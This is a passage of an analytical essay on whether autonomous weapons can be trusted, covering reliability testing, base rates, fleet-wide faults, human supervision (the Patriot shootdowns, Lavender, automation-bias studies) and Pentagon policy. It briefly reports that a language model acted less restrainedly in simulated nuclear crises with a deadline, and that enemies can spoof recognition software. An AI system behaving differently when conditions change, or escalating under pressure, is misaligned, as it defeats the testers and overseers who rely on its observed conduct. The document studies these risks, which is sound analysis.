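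Simpson would say, correctly, that the robot doesn't care whether her son lives. But a soldier who does care may still shoot out of terror of car bombs. Ronald Arkin argues that the robot can take the risk of waiting. If its makers used that advantage well, she might be safer with the robot, and could sensibly prefer it without trusting it in Simpson's sense.

On the 2019 critic's view, a civilian who has to pass a guard to reach the hospital could trust the guard, whatever the guard's character, if letting emergencies through was part of the job and she had evidence that guards did it. With a robot, she needs evidence that someone gave it such a rule and that the rule works. "Trust" may not be the right word, though, if she has no other road to the hospital. The critic notes that trust usually requires a free decision, which civilians in a war may not have.

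Now suppose the army has told the town that if drivers flash their lights in an emergency, the robot will hold its fire. The robot did so for a neighbour last month. The woman has a reason to drive on, mostly because the army wrote the rule, announced it and has kept to it so far. If the robot malfunctions and fires anyway, the army will have broken its word, and she would be right to feel betrayed by the officers who gave it.

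## What evidence would justify relying on such a weapon?

Before an army tells drivers to flash their lights at a checkpoint guarded by an armed robot, it has to know that the robot won't fire on drivers who do. One driver getting through safely is weak evidence of that. How much more evidence the army needs depends on how often the robot may make a mistake, and people who argue about autonomous weapons have different standards for this.

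### How good is good enough?

No weapon meets the simplest standard, which is perfection. Soldiers, artillery and guided missiles all sometimes kill people they shouldn't, so a rule requiring perfection would forbid them too.

Another standard compares the weapon with the average soldier or, in Erich Riesen's version, the average drone crew. This is hard to apply because soldiers vary greatly and no published field study compares them with machines. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sets a higher standard. It argues that a weapon that hunts moving targets should have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", both at identifying targets and at coping with the unexpected. If a weapon met that standard, the article argues, armies would have a duty to use it.

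In some of those circumstances, human performance is a low standard for a machine to meet. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

A commander should probably compare an autonomous weapon with the best available alternative, which may not be soldiers. Suppose infantry clearing a valley would kill ten civilians, autonomous weapons six and remotely piloted drones four. The army should send the piloted drones. If jamming rules those out, the autonomous weapons become the best option, unless the army can do without the attack. This test is less useful to someone deciding whether to buy the weapon, who doesn't yet know what the alternatives will be and so needs a limit fixed in advance.

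### Simpson and Müller's tolerance level

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) borrows the idea of a "tolerance level" from engineering. This is the degree of reliability a system must reach, given what it costs to build, how useful it is, what happens when it fails and who suffers as a result.

The first example is a bridge that must stand for 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody may be to blame, because making the bridge strong enough would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere.

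An autonomous weapon is more like Simpson and Müller's other example, the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable limit is 1 patient in 1,000, a single case can't show whether the drug meets it, so someone has to count the cases among many patients. A company that keeps within the limit may still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it has done nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller likewise think it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 fighters.

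The obvious objection is that patients agree to take a drug and expect to benefit from it. Civilians agree to nothing, and the danger seems to pass to them from soldiers who now stay at home. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. A government can choose among these policies:

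| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Halve everyone's risk** | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| **Raise the risk for a few** | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| **Help some more than others** | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

A policy could save more lives than halving everyone's risk would, but put a million people in five times as much danger. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would instead make everyone safer, though by unequal amounts. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk, and civilians would face less than they do from soldiers. Villagers below a new dam are in a similar position. The dam might burst, but they still gain if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents.

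Simpson and Müller require that a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed be lower with a force that includes autonomous weapons than with an all-human force, and also as low as the technology allows. So an army could not stop improving its weapons as soon as they made the risk slightly lower.

This is a good argument, but it makes the test somewhat too easy. An all-human force is the wrong comparison when remotely piloted drones would kill fewer civilians than either that force or one with the autonomous weapon. The risk r₂ also has to include attacks that the army would not have made if it had needed to send soldiers. Average risk can also fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose a weapon halves civilian deaths overall but often mistakes shepherds with rifles for fighters. The shepherds are in the position of the unlucky million. Simpson and Müller accept that precautions must be justifiable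 to each person at risk, so testers would have to measure the danger to shepherds separately.

Some people might dread being hunted by a machine so much that they would rather face a higher risk from soldiers. Simpson and Müller allow that this could justify a stricter limit, but they expect the dread to fade, as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills. However, shoppers got used to the tills through harmless use, and few civilians will become familiar with these weapons that way.

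### Who should set the limit?

Simpson and Müller would have governments test and license each type of weapon, as they do drugs. Engineers would be responsible for building the weapon to the required standard, and commanders for using it only in the conditions it was designed for. International organisations would hold badly governed states to account.

A drug regulator answers, at least indirectly, to the patients who take the drug. People in the path of a weapon usually can't vote in the country that sends it. That country's government also gains from a loose limit, which gets weapons into service sooner and keeps more of its own soldiers alive. So the case for an independent regulator is stronger here than for medicines, and the regulator should ideally be independent of the country as well as the army.

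The *Technology and Society* article argues that manufacturers have too little reason to be careful because the United States shields them from liability for battlefield accidents. It proposes ending that protection and requiring companies and armed forces to prove that their weapons are safe.

### How many clean trials?

Suppose a regulator allows an autonomous weapon to attack by mistake in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters with civilians. The manufacturer stages 100 encounters, and the weapon never attacks. This is weak evidence that the weapon meets the limit, because one that attacked in 1 of every 50 encounters would still have a 13% chance of getting through all 100 without an attack.

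If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 clean trials. If the weapon fails once along the way, it needs about 4,700 trials in all.

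The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Three thousand video frames of one farmer crossing one field are not independent, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Live trials are also expensive. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1 million, so firing 3,000 of them would cost $3 billion. Testers can save most of that by showing the software recorded scenes, flying the weapon without a warhead or using a simulator. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It wants testers to use more simulation and continually check the predictions against physical tests.

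Even one wrongful attack per 1,000 civilians encountered may be far too many. At that rate, a fleet of drones that encounters 50,000 civilians a day would carry out 50 wrongful attacks a day.

### Ten fighters among a thousand people

A failure rate also means little unless we know what share of the people in the area are fighters, who can be as rare as the rocket launchers in the earlier example. Suppose a village has 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, and recognition software correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. On average, it flags 9.5 fighters (95% of 10) and 49.5 civilians (5% of 990) as fighters. Only about 16% of the people flagged are fighters, so a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would hit about five civilians for each fighter.

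On a front line where 500 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same software would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95% of those flagged would be fighters. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the software as 95% accurate in both places.

For nine in ten flagged villagers to be fighters, while the software still finds 95% of the fighters, it could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian in 1,000. Showing that a weapon's error rate is that low takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

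A second check can help. If the weapon checked each flagged villager again, and the second check was as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 78% of the people flagged both times would be fighters. But a second check with the same camera and software isn't independent, because whatever made a shepherd resemble a fighter the first time, such as the rifle on his shoulder, will probably still be there.

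### Why a weapon can pass its trials and fail in war

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that all the onboard computer systems of eight American F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line, even though everyone knew the line existed.

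Large programs can contain many such surprises. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most are probably harmless, but testers can't try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

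Recognition software has a similar weakness. The *Technology and Society* article shows a program that recognises a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but misidentifies them in unusual ones, such as on their sides, which is fairly common for vehicles in war. Software has improved since 2019, but *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), still describes AI as "brittle", meaning that it struggles with tasks slightly different from those it was designed for.

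AI agents can also change their behaviour sharply when a single condition changes. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in games with a deadline, so anyone who had seen only the games without one would have overestimated its restraint.

Enemies make all this worse because they look for the conditions in which a weapon fails. Scharre expects them to hack weapons, feed them false signals and exploit their predictable habits. He also describes an experiment in which image-recognition programs identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. A certainty threshold, like the one in Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, would not have stopped a program that was so confident in a wrong answer. Simpson and Müller themselves expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works.

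If an army retrains the software to handle a new disguise, its 3,000 clean trials apply only to the old version. Testers can rerun the recorded scenes on the new version, which should catch any old mistakes that return but may miss new ones. Even a change meant only to make the software faster can have a large effect, as compression did on small language models in the *WARBENCH* tests.

### One fault in a thousand copies

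Identical autonomous weapons might all misjudge targets in the same way at the same moment, which soldiers in different places usually don't do. Scharre warns that a flaw in one weapon is likely to be in all the others, so an army has to consider how much damage the whole fleet could do before anyone stopped it.

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking someone on any given day, independently of the others. On average they make one wrongful attack a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an autonomous weapon work perfectly except in a certain kind of light, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes every copy attack a civilian. The average is still one wrongful attack a day, but the attacks happen 1,000 at a time.

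This kind of fault also makes trials misleading. If the army tested all 1,000 weapons for 300 days, it would have a 74% chance of never meeting the bad light. It would then have 300,000 days of use without a failure, counting each weapon separately, and the 3/n formula would seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. But the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and the army would have run only 300 trials for this fault, because all the weapons face the same light on a given day.

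Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, because they share orders, training and rumours. In the Black Hawk accident, one controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. Machines are easier to correct than soldiers, because engineers who understand a fault can fix it in every copy, but this helps little if the fault first appears in all of them at once.

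An army can limit the damage by releasing a few weapons at a time, giving each only a little ammunition and keeping them in a small area. Using several kinds of recognition software would also help, provided they don't all share the same weakness. Leveringhaus thinks one armed machine can do so much more damage than any single soldier that this alone makes most uses of autonomous weapons reckless. The argument is strong for a robot tank but much weaker for a small drone carrying one grenade.

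### How well does the Pentagon test its AI?

The United States publishes more about its weapons testing than most countries, and recent reports show it struggling to keep up. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the Pentagon's top weapons testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the independent test office had only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes on its oversight list. The office had received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of them.

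The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined military AI more broadly in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 378 uses of AI across the department and a new strategy that puts speed first. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

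Ten selected projects can't represent all 378. Some of the ten weren't weapons, though the group included software that recognises targets. Missing paperwork gives an outsider less reason to believe that a system works well, though this doesn't prove that it works badly.

Tests of one radar-hunting missile show how little a few trials can establish. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER succeeded in only one of three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal year 2025. On that evidence, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The failures may not have involved recognising radars. The test office expects the main operational tests to take place only after the missile enters service, which the navy plans for early in fiscal 2027.

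More trials of the same kind might not solve the problem. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that an AI system's technical measures may not match its performance in operations. Software might, for instance, identify 99% of the vehicles in a set of photographs but do much worse on images taken through smoke from a shaking drone. One remedy is to test weapons repeatedly during development, as leading companies do with complex products. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends adding more of those companies' practices to the Pentagon's rules. Repeated testing would suit software that keeps changing, but the Pentagon is short of testers.

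### Which tasks have better evidence behind them?

Relying on an autonomous weapon is easier to justify when targets have a distinctive signature, few civilians are nearby and testers can stage realistic trials. The table ranks some tasks from best to worst by how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | What helps | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Shooting down missiles close to a ship** | Few harmless things fly at a ship so fast | A friendly or civilian aircraft comes too close |
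| **Hunting military radars at sea** | Known signals and few civilians | The enemy imitates the signal, or civilians are on board |
| **Attacking tanks in empty country** | Distinctive heat and shape | Camouflage, or civilians whom nobody expected |
| **Attacking pick-up trucks with mounted guns** | A visible weapon | Civilians drive the same trucks |
| **Identifying fighters in a town** | Very little | Most people are civilians, and fighters may look just like them |

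Close-in guns come first partly because navies have used them for decades and so have experience from real use as well as trials. The enemy also can't easily make a missile look harmless while it is flying straight at the ship.

Simpson and Müller are confident that autonomous weapons could meet their requirements in air combat, at sea, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They think the weapons could soon do so when hunting Russian armour along Ukraine's eastern border, or the gun-carrying pick-ups that Islamic State used in Syria. Leveringhaus agrees that machines can identify tanks, radars and submarines more reliably than they can tell fighters from civilians. But he would allow autonomous weapons only in places such as extremely remote areas, and asks who can guarantee that an autonomous submarine won't mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel.

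Nobody can guarantee that, but Simpson and Müller argue that the submarine only has to be safer than the alternatives and as safe as engineers can make it. Their case for targeting tanks is fairly strong where civilians have left the area, but their case for targeting pick-ups is weaker. A weapon could easily mistake a drill or a load of pipes in the back for a gun, and a truck that does carry a gun may be parked outside a family's house.

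Missiles aimed at mapped buildings are more reliable than anything in the table, but they are not autonomous weapons, because people choose the building. According to the *Technology and Society* article, a Tomahawk can hit such a target from over 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres, far better than a pilot. But in 1999, planners using faulty maps supplied the wrong coordinates for an American satellite-guided bomb. It struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists. Testing the bomb's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

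Identifying people in a town is both the hardest task to perform and the hardest to test. An army could fly the weapon unarmed over a real town for months and record whom it would have attacked. That would be a much better test than staging encounters with actors. But someone would then have to find out which of those people were fighters, and in a war there is often no reliable way to do so. The fighters might also behave differently once they knew the drones were armed.

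## Does a human supervisor make the weapon trustworthy?

If testers can't establish whether a weapon would attack the wrong people in a town, an army could have a person approve each attack, or let someone veto it. Scharre calls the person who approves each attack a natural "fail-safe", because an operator who sees a weapon going wrong can stop it before it does more damage. That works only if the operator notices the problem, and in some well-documented cases nobody did.

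### What a supervisor needs

To catch a machine's mistakes, a supervisor needs:

- *Independent information.* If the screen shows only the label "rocket launcher", the supervisor can't tell whether the label is right. They need something the machine didn't produce, such as live video or a report from someone nearby.
- *Time.* They have to be able to look at that information before the weapon fires.
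- *Authority.* They must be free to refuse, without superiors treating every refusal as a delay.
- *Skill.* They must know enough about the targets, and about how the machine fails, to disagree with it for good reasons.

A supervisor who lacks any one of these may add very little. For example, an hour to review the machine's conclusion doesn't help a supervisor who has no other information to check it against.

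If a weapon needs a person's approval for each attack, it holds its fire when that person runs out of time to decide, but if the person has only a veto, the weapon goes ahead with the attack.

### Three hundred targets a day

Suppose a machine recommends N targets a day, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that the reviewer approves is

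wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c).

The table takes 300 recommendations a day, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers who work ten hours. The shares caught are invented.

| Time per target | Work needed each day | Mistakes caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 seconds** | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10% | 27 |
| **2 minutes** | 10 hours (1 reviewer) | 50% | 15 |
| **30 minutes** | 150 hours (15 reviewers) | 90% | 3 |

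One person working without a break can spend two minutes on each target. Even if that is enough time to catch half the mistakes, the person still approves 15 wrong targets a day.

A more accurate machine would help, but it would also make the reviewer less useful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people followed bad advice more often when the machine was consistently very accurate. Suppose the error rate in the example falls to 1%, and the reviewer, who now almost never sees a mistake, stops looking and catches none. Three wrong targets get through, the same number as with the worse machine and 15 careful reviewers, but now only the machine's accuracy keeps the number that low.

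### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it waits for a person to authorise each shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder,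 which should have answered a coded radio query, had probably lost power. The army had also trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how a human check failed to prevent the F-18 incident. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had units leave the system in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With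 no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

That officer had the authority to prevent the shot, but either didn't know or didn't remember that the order amounted to permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot's operating rules were "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board also blamed the friend-or-foe system, which had already done badly in exercises, and poor links between units. It recommended giving operators more control.

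The Patriots almost certainly hit all nine enemy missiles, and none of those missiles did any damage. But two of the system's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The crews had to watch for a rare mistake among thousands of harmless flights, a job that an American general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert under such conditions. The army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

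### What is known about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli intelligence tool, not a weapon, and the dispute is over how officers used its output in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* (reposted by the AI Incident Database) reported that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices. They reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they matched, and its list reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point. Fortune could not verify the accounts, which came from unnamed intelligence officers.

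If the figures are right, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, it would have taken 18,500 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong names, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

More time might not have helped, because the officers were checking that the target was male. One of them, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check would catch none of these mistakes. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human", but that the procedure saved a lot of time.

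The Israeli army denies this account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In a separate statement, it said it was "completely false" that such tools choose targets autonomously or that it uses them to make unlawful strikes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

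The directive and the anonymous accounts could both be accurate, since some officers may not have done what the directive required. Some later evidence favours the army on the length of reviews. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, write that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. They say this in a footnote and don't discuss the evidence. If they are right, any excess of wrongful strikes had more to do with the standard commanders set than with hurried reviewers.

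### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

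Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. So willingness to defer to an AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot. The differences are fairly small, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

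In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice (share of all rounds compared)** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
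| **Rejected right advice (share of all rounds compared)** | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| **Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They also paid more attention to how well tested it was, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was still in training. This is encouraging, because a good supervisor should trust a well-tested machine more than an untested one.

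But both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so most of them had little reason to prefer their own answers. Some may have felt sure of their answers without distrusting the AI in particular.

This doesn't show that officers are safe from automation bias. The cadets were volunteers who judged ten pictures, with no lives at stake, and the two groups took the test three years apart. The experiment also didn't test for mistakes in which a person does nothing because the machine raises no alarm. Everyone had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which probably protected them from the bias. An army could have its reviewers do the same, but the reviewers would then have to do the whole job themselves.

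Rejecting good advice from the machine can be just as deadly. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people, its Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts this with the Patriot cases. The army taught its crews to trust the machine, whereas the navy gave its sailors more of the work of identification and warned them that the equipment could fail. Both approaches led to disaster, so telling supervisors to be more sceptical isn't enough unless they also know when to doubt the machine.

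### How much labour is left to save?

In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 drones described earlier, automating the flying and searching eliminated 950 jobs and left 50 operators, who had three minutes for each target. If a proper check takes half an hour, the army needs 500 operators and must restore 450 of those jobs.

Human review may look less burdensome in a headquarters. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that an American corps using Maven, an AI targeting system, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff in 2003. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each would take 50 more people on ten-hour shifts, bringing the total to only 70. However, the reviewers need information that didn't come from the machine. Gathering it, for example by watching a house for a day to find out who lives there, is the sort of work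 the machine was supposed to replace.

Training supervisors also takes labour. Hawley calls it a myth that more automation requires less expertise, since operators have to understand a more complicated system well enough to know when it is wrong. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army cut its crews' training and used less experienced people. Hawley concludes that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

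The army also loses time. It can take half an hour per target for a planned strike on a building, but a delay that long removes much of the reason to automate attacks on fast-moving targets.

### Judging before the weapon is released

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people don't have to judge each target at the last moment, because they can limit the weapon's targets, area and time beforehand, as the ICRC advises. This is consistent with Scharre's account, in which an operator controls an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it goes wrong. If the operator can't correct it in time, they have to rely more on prediction, and can limit how much damage the system could do in the meantime.

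The Tornado case supports this reply. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered many types from around the world and not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. Narrower criteria might well have saved the aircraft without giving the crew more to do in the one minute they had. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would limit where the system could fire. Officers can set such limits calmly, with lawyers and engineers present, and one decision covers many possible attacks, so this takes far less labour than checking every target.

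Limits set in advance would not have saved the F-18 so easily, because the radar showed a ballistic missile, the kind of target the Patriot was there to shoot down. Such limits also work badly where the facts change quickly, as when a combatant surrenders.

Balis and O'Neill call the insistence on meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response" to the problem of trust, because AI is advancing fast and spreading through much of military decision-making. They would put more effort into retraining commanders and reorganising headquarters. They are right that adding a supervisor to a badly run organisation achieves little. But their paper is mostly about AI that helps commanders decide, and they give no reason to drop a check that works, such as having a second analyst confirm who is in a building.

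### Who gets the blame?

Supervision can create the opposite problem to a responsibility gap, because it provides someone to blame who could not have prevented the death.

After the F-18 was lost, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", saying the officer should have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. American investigators were less critical of those who shot down the Tornado, finding that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 US military news story.

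*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to both the Patriot and the *Vincennes* accidents, though it accepts that human error played a part. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the design of newer weapons largely determines, before they enter service, whether anyone can supervise them properly. ARI therefore wants officials to certify the design before they award a contract.

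An officer who has an hour and a live video feed but approves a strike after a glance deserves blame. So does one who knows that a system is often wrong and could insist on a better check, but doesn't. But if a commander gives one reviewer 300 targets a day, the commander has chosen how carefully the reviewer can look, and should answer for the mistakes that follow. An army could make it easier to judge who is to blame by recording what each reviewer saw, how long they had and what happened the last time someone refused to approve a strike.

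## What conditions have states, armies and companies set?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. An army that uses one must obey the general laws of war and its own government's rules, and the company that supplies the software may add conditions. Most of these rules are more specific about who must approve a weapon, or what it may attack, than about how often it may be wrong.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

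The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

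These details come from the directive's January 2023 version. Some may be out of date, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must now also review it every year.

Under the 2023 text, three senior officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon twice:

1. *Before formal development*, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to people who aren't targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
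2. *Before the weapon enters service*, they check the test results, the operators' training and the completed legal review. The tests must be realistic and include an enemy's likely countermeasures. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

If engineers later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, it has to go through both reviews again.

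Some weapons can skip the senior reviews, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. A close-in gun fits this exemption well, and a Patriot battery would probably qualify too, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior reviews for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

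The directive does not define "appropriate". The Federalist Society opinion piece *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges* suggests that a commander who launches a drone with preset limits on area and time may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. That reading seems fair, since the directive provides a way to approve weapons that attack without further intervention.

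The directive also doesn't set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks. It requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability. A tester who has run 3,000 trials without a failure therefore can't tell from the directive whether that is enough.

The public can't easily find out how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process. The Pentagon had still disclosed little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

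Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that a hurried rewrite could lead to more friendly fire. If an American weapon attacked an ally's forces by mistake, the ally might close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego points out that this gives an enemy a reason to trick a weapon into such an attack.

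### An attempt to put the rules into law

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the Pentagon's review process law. The Pentagon could then no longer change the process by rewriting its own directive. Under the draft, human judgment requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses.

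Taken literally, the supervision requirement would rule out a drone that hunts for targets without a radio link, the case in which autonomy has the most military value. The committee probably did not intend this, since its draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

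The bill also relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that weapons work as expected. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review every new weapon. Under Article 36, they must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never joined the protocol, but its own policies require similar reviews.

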